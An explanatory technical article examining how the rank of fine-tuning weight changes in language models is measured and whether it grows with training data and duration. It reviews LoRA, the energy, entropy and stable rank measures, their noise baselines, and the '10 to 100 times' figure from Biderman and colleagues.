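# How the Rank of Fine-Tuning Weight Changes Grows with Training Data and Duration

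## What is the rank of a weight change, and how is it measured?

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Most of what the model has learned is stored in its weight matrices, the tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Fine-tuning adds a new matrix to each weight matrix it trains, and the rank of the added matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A rank-1 change responds to a single pattern in the layer's input and shifts the output along a single line, while a full-rank change can alter the response to every pattern separately.

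If fine-tuning on more data or for longer uses more of these directions, adapters might fall short on large data sets, because an adapter saves computing resources by allowing only a few directions. This concern became pressing when Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, reported that full fine-tuning of the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on code gave ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters. The meaning of such a figure depends on how rank is defined. Almost every real weight change has full rank in the strict sense, so researchers count directions by looser rules, which can give very different counts for the same matrix.

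The kinds of fine-tuning differ considerably in how much data they use. Continued pretraining continues the model's original training in next-token prediction, but on raw text or code from one domain; Biderman and colleagues used up to 20 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, uses prompts with written target answers, and their two SFT data sets held about 73 million and 103 million tokens. Preference optimisation, most often by a method called DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the preferred one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward might be a point for each correct solution to a mathematics problem.

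### The weight change and the adapter

Write $W_0$ for a weight matrix before fine-tuning and $W_1$ for the same matrix afterwards. The weight change is the difference,

$$\Delta W = W_1 - W_0 .$$

An attention module is the part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. In Llama-2-7B, the module's query matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so its ΔW contains about 16.8 million numbers. Full fine-tuning can change all of them and does not limit the rank of ΔW.

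The standard tool for finding the directions in a matrix is the singular value decomposition, which splits ΔW into a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The input directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions $u_i$, so the pieces count as independent. The matrix's energy is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, and $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ is the share of the energy in direction $i$. Among all matrices of rank $k$, the sum of the first $k$ pieces is closest to ΔW, and its squared error equals the energy of the pieces left out. The singular values of a full fine-tune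 therefore give the smallest error that any adapter of a chosen rank could achieve in copying it.

The usual adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It leaves the original matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A .$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The adapter reduces its input to $r$ numbers before producing its output, so the rank of the weight change cannot exceed $r$. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. After training, the scaled product can be added to $W_0$, and the model then runs as fast as it did before the adapter was added.

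LoRA trains $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ parameters instead of $d_{in} \times d_{out}$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, that is 131,072 parameters, under 1% of the original 16.8 million. Biderman and colleagues report that most LoRA papers use ranks of 8 to 64, and even at rank 64 an adapter has access to fewer than 2% of the 4,096 possible directions. Whether that is a handicap depends partly on how much there is to learn. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, treats the adapter as having a limited capacity for information and discusses when a training set exceeds it. On this view, a small adapter should be enough for a small data set but not for a sufficiently large one. Raising LoRA's rank also raises its parameter count, but the parameter count limits how many numbers training can set, while the rank limits how many directions those numbers can act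 on.

### Why low rank seemed likely

The expectation that a few directions would do goes back to two papers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wanted to know why a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can learn a task from a few thousand examples. They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d),$$

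where $\theta_0$ holds all the pretrained weights, $\theta_d$ is a short list of $d$ trainable numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads those few numbers over all the weights. They then looked for the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a text model of 355 million parameters, about 200 numbers were enough on MRPC, a set of roughly 3,700 sentence pairs in which the model has to recognise paraphrases. On QQP, a similar task about pairs of questions with some 363,000 examples, the figure was about 800.

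This result does not show that ΔW has low rank. The smallest such $d$, called the intrinsic dimension, counts free parameters under a random projection. The projection spreads each trained number over whole matrices, so even $d = 1$ will generally produce a ΔW of full rank. The comparison of MRPC with QQP also provides little evidence about growth with data, because the target is 90% of whatever full fine-tuning achieves on the same data set. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that this definition reduces the influence of data set size.

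The finding inspired Hu and colleagues to propose a separate hypothesis, that the weight change has a low "intrinsic rank". They tested it on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, by training adapters of different ranks on the query and value matrices of the attention modules. On WikiSQL, where the model turns English questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it was 91.3% at rank 1 and 91.4% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning reached 73.8% on WikiSQL and 89.5% on MultiNLI. When they compared the directions inside a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter, only about one direction clearly matched, and they suspected that most of the others held random noise picked up during training.

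This showed that a low-rank weight change can be good enough for these tasks. It did not show what full fine-tuning does when its rank is not constrained, because every matrix in the experiment was an adapter. Hu and colleagues also warned in a footnote against expecting a small $r$ to work for every data set, and gave the example of a task in a language the model had not seen in pretraining. Biderman and colleagues similarly criticized both early papers for using tasks that are easy for modern models and easier than code and mathematics.

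### Four ways to count directions

The textbook definition, the algebraic rank, is the number of singular values above zero:

$$\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W) = \#\{\, i : \sigma_i > 0 \,\}.$$

Exact rank is close to useless for trained networks. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call it ill-posed because a tiny perturbation of the entries can change it, and rounding errors in a single training run introduce millions of these. One fix is to ignore singular values below some cutoff, such as 1% of the largest, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and a low one still counts nearly all of them.

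Energy rank is the measure behind the figure of 10 to 100 times. It is the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share of the energy, here 90%:

$$k_{0.9} = \min\Big\{\, k : \sum_{i \le k} p_i \ge 0.9 \,\Big\}.$$

Biderman and colleagues describe the energy rank $k_{0.9}$ as the rank needed to explain 90% of the variance in the matrix, out of a maximum of 4,096. This measure is useful because an adapter of that rank could reproduce ΔW with at most a tenth of its energy missing. Papers use different thresholds, however. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of editing and unlearning in models trained on synthetic data, uses 95% and reports that a single edit gave energy ranks under 40 in a model with a full rank of 256. These ranks cannot be compared directly with 90% ranks, even as fractions of the maximum.

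Entropy effective rank dispenses with a cutoff. The definition dates from 2007, when Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, divided each singular value by the sum of them all and took the exponential of the entropy of the result:

$$\operatorname{erank}(\Delta W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

A matrix with $k$ equal singular values and zeros elsewhere has an effective rank of exactly $k$, and any unevenness among the $k$ values lowers it. Some papers use the energy shares $p_i$ instead of the $q_i$ and also call the result effective rank. The two versions can differ by a factor of more than sixty, because squaring the singular values reduces the relative weight of the small ones.

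Stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction:

$$\operatorname{sr}(\Delta W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}.$$

The stable rank lies between 1 and the algebraic rank and changes little under small perturbations. In an example from Ipsen and Saibaba, each singular value is half the one before it, so the matrix has full algebraic rank, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3. However, the stable rank depends heavily on the matrix's strongest direction. The algebraic rank of $A + B$ is at most the rank of $A$ plus the rank of $B$, but Ipsen and Saibaba show that stable ranks do not follow this rule. Two successive weight changes can each have a stable rank near 1 and still add up to a change with a high stable rank if their strongest directions cancel. A rise in stable rank during training could therefore come from the largest singular value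 shrinking, even if the weight change gains no new directions.

Most of these measures belong to one family. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, writes it as

$$R_a = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,a}\Big)^{1/(1-a)} .$$

$R_a$ is the algebraic rank at order $a = 0$, the entropy rank computed from energy shares in the limit $a \to 1$, and the stable rank in the limit $a \to \infty$. As the order increases, strong directions count for more and weak ones for less, and $R_a$ falls or stays the same. The stable rank of any matrix therefore cannot exceed its entropy rank, so a lower stable rank is not a finding about fine-tuning. Rescaling ΔW, for example by doubling every entry, changes none of these measures, so rank does not measure how far the weights have moved.

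### The value for pure noise

Interpreting any of these measures requires its noise baseline, the value it gives for a random matrix of the same shape. A matrix of random numbers has a 90% energy rank of about 2,090 out of 4,096, so a rank of 2,000 doesn't by itself show that a weight change has much content.

For stable rank the baseline takes two steps. Fill an $m$ by $n$ matrix with independent random numbers of variance 1. Its energy is then close to $mn$, one unit for each entry, and random matrix theory puts its largest singular value close to $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n}$. Dividing gives

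$$\operatorname{sr}_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2},$$

which for a square matrix is a quarter of full rank, or 1,024 out of 4,096. Altaf checked the formula on the difference between two random initialisations of the same small model. For its square matrices the prediction was 0.250 of full rank and the measured values were 0.251 and 0.252. For matrices of 128 by 896 the prediction was 0.527, and the measurements came to about 0.536. Shape therefore matters a good deal. A stable rank at 30% of the maximum is above noise in a square matrix and far below it in an elongated one, which complicates any comparison between attention matrices and the wider matrices elsewhere in a layer.

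Random matrices provide baselines for the other measures too. A random matrix has full algebraic rank. If it is large and square, the distribution of its singular values gives a 90% energy rank of about 51% of full rank and a 95% energy rank of about 61%, which is one reason studies that use different thresholds are hard to compare. Entropy effective rank is about 80% of full rank in Roy and Vetterli's version and about 61% when calculated from energy shares. Because these baselines are so high, energy or entropy rank leaves little room to distinguish a noisier matrix from a less noisy one, whereas stable rank can fall far below its baseline. In Altaf's instruction, Wikipedia, code and preference fine-tunes, the 90% energy rank was 24–35% below the random-matrix baseline and the stable rank was 78–94% below.

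### An illustration with 16 strong directions

A made-up case shows how far the measures can drift apart. Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 weight change has 16 equally strong directions that hold a share $s$ of the energy, and the other 4,080 directions divide the rest evenly. The stable rank is then $16/s$. When $s$ is at least 0.9, the strong directions alone reach the 90% mark and the energy rank is at most 16. Below that, weak directions have to make up the difference, and the energy rank becomes

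$$k_{0.9} \approx 16 + 4{,}080 \times \frac{0.9 - s}{1 - s}.$$

The table gives the results for four values of $s$, with a random square matrix of the same size for comparison.

| Energy in the 16 strong directions | 90% energy rank | Entropy effective rank (singular values) | Entropy effective rank (energy shares) | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 2,630 | 39 | 18 |
| 85% | 1,380 | 2,920 | 56 | 19 |
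| 80% | 2,060 | 3,120 | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 3,280 | 3,680 | 510 | 32 |
| Random matrix | 2,090 | 3,300 | 2,480 | 1,024 |

Moving 5% of the energy out of the strong directions, from the first row to the second, multiplies the energy rank by 86 but raises the stable rank by only one. In the third row, the energy rank is almost the same as for noise, although 16 of the 4,096 directions still hold four fifths of the energy. The fourth row exceeds the noise value because the invented tail is perfectly flat, whereas the singular values of a random matrix range down to almost zero. Real spectra fall more smoothly, so a real energy rank would rise without the sudden jump at 90%. Still, the reported rank of ΔW could rise a hundredfold during training while the main directions barely changed in relative strength.

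A rank-16 adapter could hold all 16 strong directions in every row of the table. Across those rows, the energy it missed would grow from 10% to 50% as the energy rank went from 16 to 3,280. How much that missing energy matters depends on how it affects the model's answers, which singular values don't measure. Biderman and colleagues concede that rebuilding the weight matrix may take a higher rank than doing the task. *Behemoth* goes further and concludes, for its small synthetic models, that the measured rank of a full fine-tune is not a helpful guide to choosing an adapter's rank.

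## Where does the figure of 10 to 100 times typical adapter rank come from?

The figure comes from one analysis of one model trained on one kind of data. Biderman and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, and adapters of the usual ranks did worse. To find out why, they examined the weight changes from full fine-tuning and calculated what rank an adapter would need to approximate them. They analyzed only continued pretraining on code, where they saw drastic differences between the two methods. That was a sensible place to look for an explanation, but a high rank was also likely there, so the figure may not be typical of fine-tuning in general.

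### The training run

Each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers has seven large weight matrices. Four are in the attention module and are 4,096 by 4,096. The other three are in the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately, and have dimensions of 4,096 and 11,008. None of the seven can have a rank above 4,096.

Biderman and colleagues trained the model on Python files from StarCoder, a collection of permissively licensed code from GitHub. They computed the weight changes after 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 20 billion tokens. The eight checkpoints come from one long run, so they are not independent. For each shorter duration, the researchers went back to an earlier point in that run and redid the last fifth of the training while lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to zero.

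Each step used 192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 786,000 tokens. The first checkpoint comes after roughly 320 steps and the last after roughly 25,400. Between them, the amount of code and the number of steps both grow by a factor of 80, so the run cannot show whether a rise in rank comes from new data or from longer training.

Two of the training settings could also affect the ranks. The learning rate rose to its full value over the first 1,000 steps, and if the short runs kept this schedule, they had not reached that value by the checkpoints at 0.25 and 0.5 billion tokens. The optimiser was LionW, which changes every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradients only to decide whether to increase or decrease it. Replacing the entries of a low-rank matrix with their signs usually gives a matrix of much higher rank, so LionW may have raised the ranks from the start. Biderman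 and colleagues compared LionW with the more common AdamW on benchmark scores but not on ranks.

### One query matrix in detail

The analysis began with a single example, the query matrix of layer 26, and computed the singular values of the pretrained matrix $W_0$, the fine-tuned matrix $W_1$ and the weight change ΔW. All three sets of singular values fall off slowly and in much the same way, although those of ΔW are far smaller. About 2,000 of the 4,096 directions hold 90% of the energy in each matrix. The figure's caption gives a looser value, more than 1,500.

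Fine-tuning therefore barely altered the singular values of the full matrix, even though the change itself was spread over about half of the possible directions. Biderman and colleagues saw nothing extraordinary in this and argued that a little random noise would have a similar effect. To illustrate the point, they generated two random matrices $A$ and $B$, each 1,000 by 1,000, and compared $A$ with $A + cB$ for small values of $c$. The arithmetic is simple when the entries are independent with variance 1. The entries of the sum have variance $1 + c^2$, so its singular values are larger than those of $A$ by a factor of about

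$$\sqrt{1 + c^2} \approx 1.005 \quad \text{for } c = 0.1 .$$

Adding a full-rank matrix a tenth the size of the original changes the singular values by about half a percent. The demonstration is somewhat artificial, because $A$ is random and a trained weight matrix isn't, but it still shows that the singular values of $W_1$ are a poor guide to the rank of ΔW. A small rank-1 change would also leave them nearly the same, so only the singular values of ΔW can distinguish the two cases.

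The rank of about 2,000 for the query matrix is close to the 2,090 expected of pure noise. Biderman and colleagues instead link it to Zeng and Lee's proof that adapters of half the full rank are enough to approximate any transformer well. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the proof covers every possible target model and so doesn't show which changes training makes in practice.

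### Ranks across the whole model

Biderman and colleagues then calculated the 90% energy rank for each type of matrix in every layer. Ranks were higher in the MLP than in the attention module, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. They plotted the individual ranks but did not tabulate them, so any numbers have to be read off the plots. Leon Ericsson's May 2024 blog notes on the paper put the attention matrices at 1,000 to 2,000 and the MLP matrices at 2,000 to 2,800. These are one reader's estimates, but they agree with the roughly 2,000 reported for the query matrix.

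The shapes of the matrices explain at least part of the difference between MLP and attention. Elongated random matrices have more even singular values than square ones, so it takes more directions to capture 90% of their energy. In theory, a random 4,096 by 11,008 matrix has a 90% energy rank of about 2,900, compared with 2,090 for a square one. Dividing Ericsson's values by these baselines gives 48–96% for attention and 69–96% for the MLP, so the difference disappears at the upper end of the ranges but remains at the lower end. A higher MLP rank is therefore weak evidence that the MLP learned more from the code than the attention module.

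### From a multiple to an actual rank

Typical adapter ranks run from 8 to 64, so the range meant by "10 to 100 times" depends on the adapter. It is 160 to 1,600 for an adapter of rank 16 and 640 to 6,400 for one of rank 64. A rank of 6,400 is impossible in a matrix whose maximum rank is 4,096. In such a matrix, a multiple of 100 is possible only for adapters of rank 40 or below.

The table applies the multiple to four adapter ranks, including 256, the highest that Biderman and colleagues trained. The last three columns instead start from energy ranks within Ericsson's ranges and work back to the multiple.

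| Adapter rank | 10 times | 100 times | Multiple at energy rank 1,000 | Multiple at energy rank 2,000 | Multiple at energy rank 2,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 800 | 125 | 250 | 350 |
| 16 | 160 | 1,600 | 63 | 125 | 175 |
| 64 | 640 | impossible | 16 | 31 | 44 |
| 256 | 2,560 | impossible | 4 | 8 | 11 |

The published figure is best read as an order of magnitude, because the multiple can exceed 100 with small adapters and mostly falls below 10 with an adapter of rank 256. The figure also compares an adapter's maximum rank with the energy rank of the full fine-tune. An adapter of rank 64 might hold 90% of its energy in far fewer than 64 directions, so using the energy rank for both would make the multiple larger.

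Even a square matrix of pure noise would come out at 33 times the rank of a rank-64 adapter and 261 times that of a rank-8 adapter.

### High from the start, then slowly rising

The multiple of 10 to 100 describes the earliest checkpoint, at 0.25 billion tokens, so the rank was already far above adapter ranks after about 320 steps. Biderman and colleagues separately found that the rank rises with more training, but they do not give a rate. Their introduction mentions the growth and the multiple in the same sentence, which can give the impression that the rank started near that of an adapter and climbed to 100 times as much over 20 billion tokens.

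Ericsson's values allow a rough limit on the later growth. If they cover all eight checkpoints, every attention matrix stayed between 1,000 and 2,000, so none of them can have more than doubled its rank between the first checkpoint and the last. For the MLP matrices the limit is a factor of 1.4. A doubling of rank over an 80-fold increase in tokens corresponds to growth with the power

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 80} \approx 0.16$$

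of the number of tokens. At that rate, doubling the training data would add about 12% to the rank. At least half of the final rank was thus present at the first checkpoint, when the model solved 15% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python programming test, compared with 26% at the end.

The run's first checkpoint is at 0.25 billion tokens, so we can't tell how the rank changed before then. This is a serious gap for instruction tuning, because one pass through the code instruction set that Biderman and colleagues used takes only 73 million tokens, less than a third of the way to that checkpoint. The rank could have climbed steadily over the 320 steps before the checkpoint or jumped almost at once, and the two possibilities have different implications for small data sets.

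### Why the figure does not describe instruction tuning

Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned models in four settings, using code and mathematics data for both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. They analysed the singular values in only one of the four. This restriction is easy to miss because the title of the relevant section refers to "code and math", and the abstract gives the figure after describing both training regimes, with no mention of where it was obtained. Later writers have repeated the figure without the restriction. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, presents it as a result about full fine-tuning that may explain why full fine-tuning is more accurate on specialised tasks.

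The original version of the paper, from May 2024, may have contributed to the confusion because its discussion of the limits of the spectral analysis did not mention instruction tuning. In the revised version of September 2024, Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only continued pretraining and say that full fine-tuning on instructions might have a lower rank.

Later measurements suggest that the type of data has little effect on the rank when the amount is the same. Altaf fully fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, using the same number of tokens for each. The 90% energy rank was 53–54% of the maximum for all three types in the model with half a billion parameters, and 42–44% in the one with 360 million. Each run used only five or six million tokens, about a fiftieth of the number Biderman and colleagues had used by their first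 checkpoint. Instruction data can therefore give a high energy rank even in a short run, at least in small models.

Another, larger example from outside code pretraining is *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), which used full fine-tuning to teach a model of three billion parameters to carry out multi-step procedures. In the version trained on travel tasks, the strongest 128 directions of each weight change held an average of 42.5% of the energy, so the 90% energy rank must have been well above 128. Neither study repeats the original measurement on Llama-2-7B. They make it less likely that instruction tuning produces changes of very low rank, but the figure of 10 to 100 times is still a result about code pretraining.

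### Whether a low-rank solution could do as well

Biderman and colleagues suggest that the high rank of full fine-tuning may explain some of the gap between it and adapters. They caution that their analysis shows which solutions full fine-tuning typically finds, and does not rule out low-rank solutions that work equally well. A model with billions of weights can usually reach similar performance with many different settings. The training objective of full fine-tuning does not favour low-rank weight changes, so nothing steers the optimiser towards one even if it exists. Adapter training is restricted to low-rank changes from the start, and the best solution it can find need not resemble a compressed copy of the full fine-tune.

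In their own experiments, an adapter of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning in instruction tuning on code but fell short in continued pretraining on code. The shortfall is consistent with a real need for more directions, but it could also have other causes, such as a learning rate less suited to the adapter.

A more direct test would be to keep only the strongest $k$ directions of ΔW, add them back to the pretrained weights and rerun the programming test at different values of $k$. If performance recovered fully at $k = 50$, the other 1,950 or so directions counted in the energy rank would be irrelevant to the task. If performance kept improving up to $k = 2{,}000$, the case for high-rank training would be much stronger. Biderman and colleagues did not report such a test.

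## Does the rank keep rising with more data and longer training?

In the Llama-2-7B run, the amount of code and the number of steps grew together, so it is unclear which of them raised the rank. In most newer measurements on other models, longer supervised training spreads a weight change over more directions, but the growth is slow and depends on the learning rate and the kind of text. The rank inside adapters falls under reinforcement learning.

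### Four quantities that usually grow together

"More training" can mean more distinct examples, more tokens, more optimiser steps or a larger movement of the weights. Total tokens count everything the model reads, repeats included. An optimiser step is one update of the weights, made after the model has read a batch of examples. If a training set has $D$ distinct examples with an average length of $L$ tokens, and the model reads it $E$ times in batches of $B$, then

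$$\text{steps} = \frac{E D}{B}, \qquad \text{tokens} = E D L .$$

Training on a thousand examples ten times takes the same number of steps as training on ten thousand examples once, and uses the same number of tokens if the examples are equally long. The second run has ten times as many distinct examples.

Relative displacement is the size of the weight change divided by the size of the starting weights,

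$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\lVert W_0 \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of a matrix's energy. Displacement is an outcome of training, and nobody sets it directly. A higher learning rate can raise it while examples, tokens and steps all stay the same. It also need not grow smoothly with duration. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) followed the weights of a four-billion-parameter model through supervised training on mathematics. A moderate amount of training moved them modestly and evenly, but excessive training produced very large shifts with sharp spikes.

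### Longer training on code

The best-controlled comparison on language models comes from Altaf, who fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. Each step used 16 sequences of up to 512 tokens, and each run made three passes over its data. The first code runs used as many tokens as the instruction runs but took far fewer steps, because Python files are long and fill their sequences. Altaf therefore trained both models on code again for about as many steps as the instruction runs, using 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the first code runs.

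The table includes a control in which the model trained on Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. The number of distinct sequences is calculated from the number of steps, the batch size and the three passes over the data. The size of ΔW is absolute, not relative to the size of the starting weights. All runs of a model start from the same weights, so the absolute and relative sizes are proportional within a model. Stable rank is given as a fraction of its maximum possible value.

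| Model and data | Distinct sequences | Total tokens | Steps | Size of ΔW | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, code | 3,600 | 5 million | 680 | 6.3 | 0.094 |
| Qwen, more code | 9,700 | 14 million | 1,820 | 10.1 | 0.114 |
| Qwen, instructions | 10,000 | 5 million | 1,840 | 10.4 | 0.097 |
| Qwen, Wikipedia | 10,200 | 5 million | 1,910 | 12.1 | 0.093 |
| Qwen, shuffled words | 10,200 | 5 million | 1,920 | 12.3 | 0.042 |
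| SmolLM2, code | 3,800 | 6 million | 720 | 8.8 | 0.034 |
| SmolLM2, more code | 9,600 | 14 million | 1,800 | 14.6 | 0.042 |
| SmolLM2, instructions | 10,000 | 6 million | 1,840 | 14.9 | 0.025 |
| SmolLM2, Wikipedia | 11,100 | 6 million | 2,080 | 17.4 | 0.020 |
| SmolLM2, shuffled words | 11,100 | 6 million | 2,090 | 20.8 | 0.009 |

With more code, the stable rank rose by 21% on Qwen and 24% on SmolLM2. When Altaf repeated the shorter code runs with a new seed and a new sample of files, the stable rank changed by less than 0.001. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although each of the longer runs used only one seed.

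The rise in stable rank remains when the strongest direction is left out of the calculation, from 0.123 to 0.141 on Qwen and from 0.051 to 0.060 on SmolLM2. The weakening of that direction, which can raise stable rank by itself, therefore doesn't explain the whole rise. The shorter and longer code runs also shared some of their leading directions. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of each run on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones 0.02 to 0.04. The overlap was 0.37 on Qwen and 0.54 on SmolLM2, higher than between two short code runs with different seeds (0.26 and 0.34).

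If the growth follows a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is about

$$\frac{\ln(0.114/0.094)}{\ln(1{,}820/680)} \approx 0.20$$

on Qwen and 0.23 on SmolLM2, taking the ratio of steps as the ratio of tokens. Doubling the code would then add roughly 15% to the stable rank. Two points per model are too few to establish a power law, of course. The exponent looks similar to the limit of 0.16 worked out above for attention matrices in the Llama-2-7B run, but that limit concerns the 90% energy rank, and Altaf reports only stable rank for the longer code runs.

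These runs don't separate the four quantities either, because going from the shorter to the longer run raised distinct sequences, tokens and steps by about the same factor and made ΔW 1.6 to 1.7 times as large. The learning rate also decays over the length of each run, so a longer run spends more steps at a high rate.

The other rows of the table help a little. On Qwen, the runs on code, instructions and Wikipedia used equal numbers of tokens, and their stable ranks agree to within 0.004, even though the Wikipedia run took almost three times as many steps as the code run and moved the weights about twice as far. Alone, the Qwen results would suggest that the number of tokens matters and the other quantities don't, but on SmolLM2 the stable rank falls from 0.034 for code to 0.020 for Wikipedia at equal tokens. This happens even though the Wikipedia run had more distinct sequences, took more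 steps and moved the weights farther. Since the kind of text changes in all these comparisons, its effect could hide or imitate an effect of the number of steps.

On Qwen, the shuffled-word and ordinary Wikipedia runs nearly match in examples, tokens, steps and displacement, but one has a stable rank of 0.042 and the other 0.093. No formula based only on those four quantities could predict both values.

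### Repeated passes over a fixed set

One way to test whether new examples matter is to hold the number of training steps fixed and vary the number of distinct examples. Another is to train on one fixed set for many passes and measure ΔW along the way. A literature search in December 2026 found no full SFT run of either kind on a model that generates text. The closest substitutes are experiments on an image model and an older text model.

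Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, fully fine-tuned the image model DINOv3 for 100 passes over each of two data sets. One was PASCAL VOC, where the model has to assign each pixel of a photograph to an object class. On PASCAL VOC, the entropy effective rank of the weight change, computed from its singular values, rose from 0.105 of the maximum at pass 10 to 0.314 at pass 100. The training images stayed the same, so the rank can triple without new examples.

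The extra directions did not improve the model, whose score on held-out VOC images fell from 78.0 to 74.0 over the same 90 passes. On Flowers-102, where the model identifies flower species, accuracy hardly changed (97.6% and 97.7%) and the rank rose less. Displacement was small on both data sets, at 5.9% of the starting weights on VOC and 2.7% on Flowers-102. These long runs began with twice the usual learning rate, which may have raised the ranks.

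Turkoglu and colleagues also varied the learning rate of DINOv3 on the same two data sets. Rates above the best one gave a higher entropy rank, worse performance and larger displacement, though displacement never exceeded 15%. This is the closest thing to a test that changes displacement while keeping examples and steps fixed, but the learning rate could also affect rank in other ways.

Across models, how far the weights move is a poor predictor of the change's rank on its own. On a task of recognising crops from satellite data, fine-tuning moved the attention weights of a model called Presto by 143% of their original size, and the change had an entropy rank of 0.416 of the maximum. The weights of another model, Tessera, moved by only 42%, but the change had an entropy rank of 0.760 of the maximum. This comparison is rough because Presto's matrices are unusually small.

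In *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) tracked the singular values of ΔW while fully fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The energy quickly became concentrated in relatively few directions, and the effective rank of ΔW ended up well below that of the pretrained weights. After the early drop, the effective rank changed differently across tasks and across matrices of the same layer, in a way Ryu and his co-authors call "unpredictable and dynamic". The rank therefore does not always rise steadily, at least in a model of this size on short classification tasks.

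They also scored the model with low-rank approximations of its weight changes, a version of the truncation test that is missing for Llama-2-7B. The tasks include MRPC and QQP, the small and large paraphrase sets described earlier, and MultiNLI. They also include RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, and CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Task | Full weight change | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
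|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 90.1 | 83.7 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 86.0 | 89.8 | 92.0 |
| MRPC | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| RTE | 88.8 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| CoLA | 67.8 | 63.4 | 65.8 | 67.7 |

MultiNLI and QQP lost the most at rank 8. Training on them took about 37 times as long as on the other tasks at the same batch size, and Ryu and colleagues suspect that their weight changes were much larger. QQP still fell 2.4 points short at rank 64, while MRPC was only half a point short. This suggests that long training on a large dataset can produce a change whose weaker directions matter more to the task. But RTE and CoLA also lost four points or more at rank 8 despite much shorter training, and MultiNLI had recovered almost completely by rank 64.

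In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They could discard up to half of the singular values of ΔW, starting with the smallest, without a significant loss of quality, and larger models tolerated more truncation. When they continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 10, 20 or 50 billion tokens, its mathematics score levelled off at 20 billion. If the rank kept rising beyond that point, the added directions did little for that score. Their main spectral finding is that the singular values of the full weight matrices barely changed. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) also reports negligible changes in the singular values of the attention matrices during both SFT and RL. As the example with random matrices showed, ΔW can have almost any rank even when these singular values barely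 change.

### Adapters in supervised and reinforcement learning

An adapter has a fixed maximum rank, but its energy can spread over the available directions or gather in a few of them. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the energy was distributed in rank-16 adapters on eight models. These were Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with three billion and Qwen2.5-Math with seven billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The training data came from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems.

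Their measure, which runs from 1 to 16, is the entropy effective rank computed from energy shares and averaged over all adapters in a model. An adapter made of two random matrices would score just under 16 because its 16 singular values would be almost equal.

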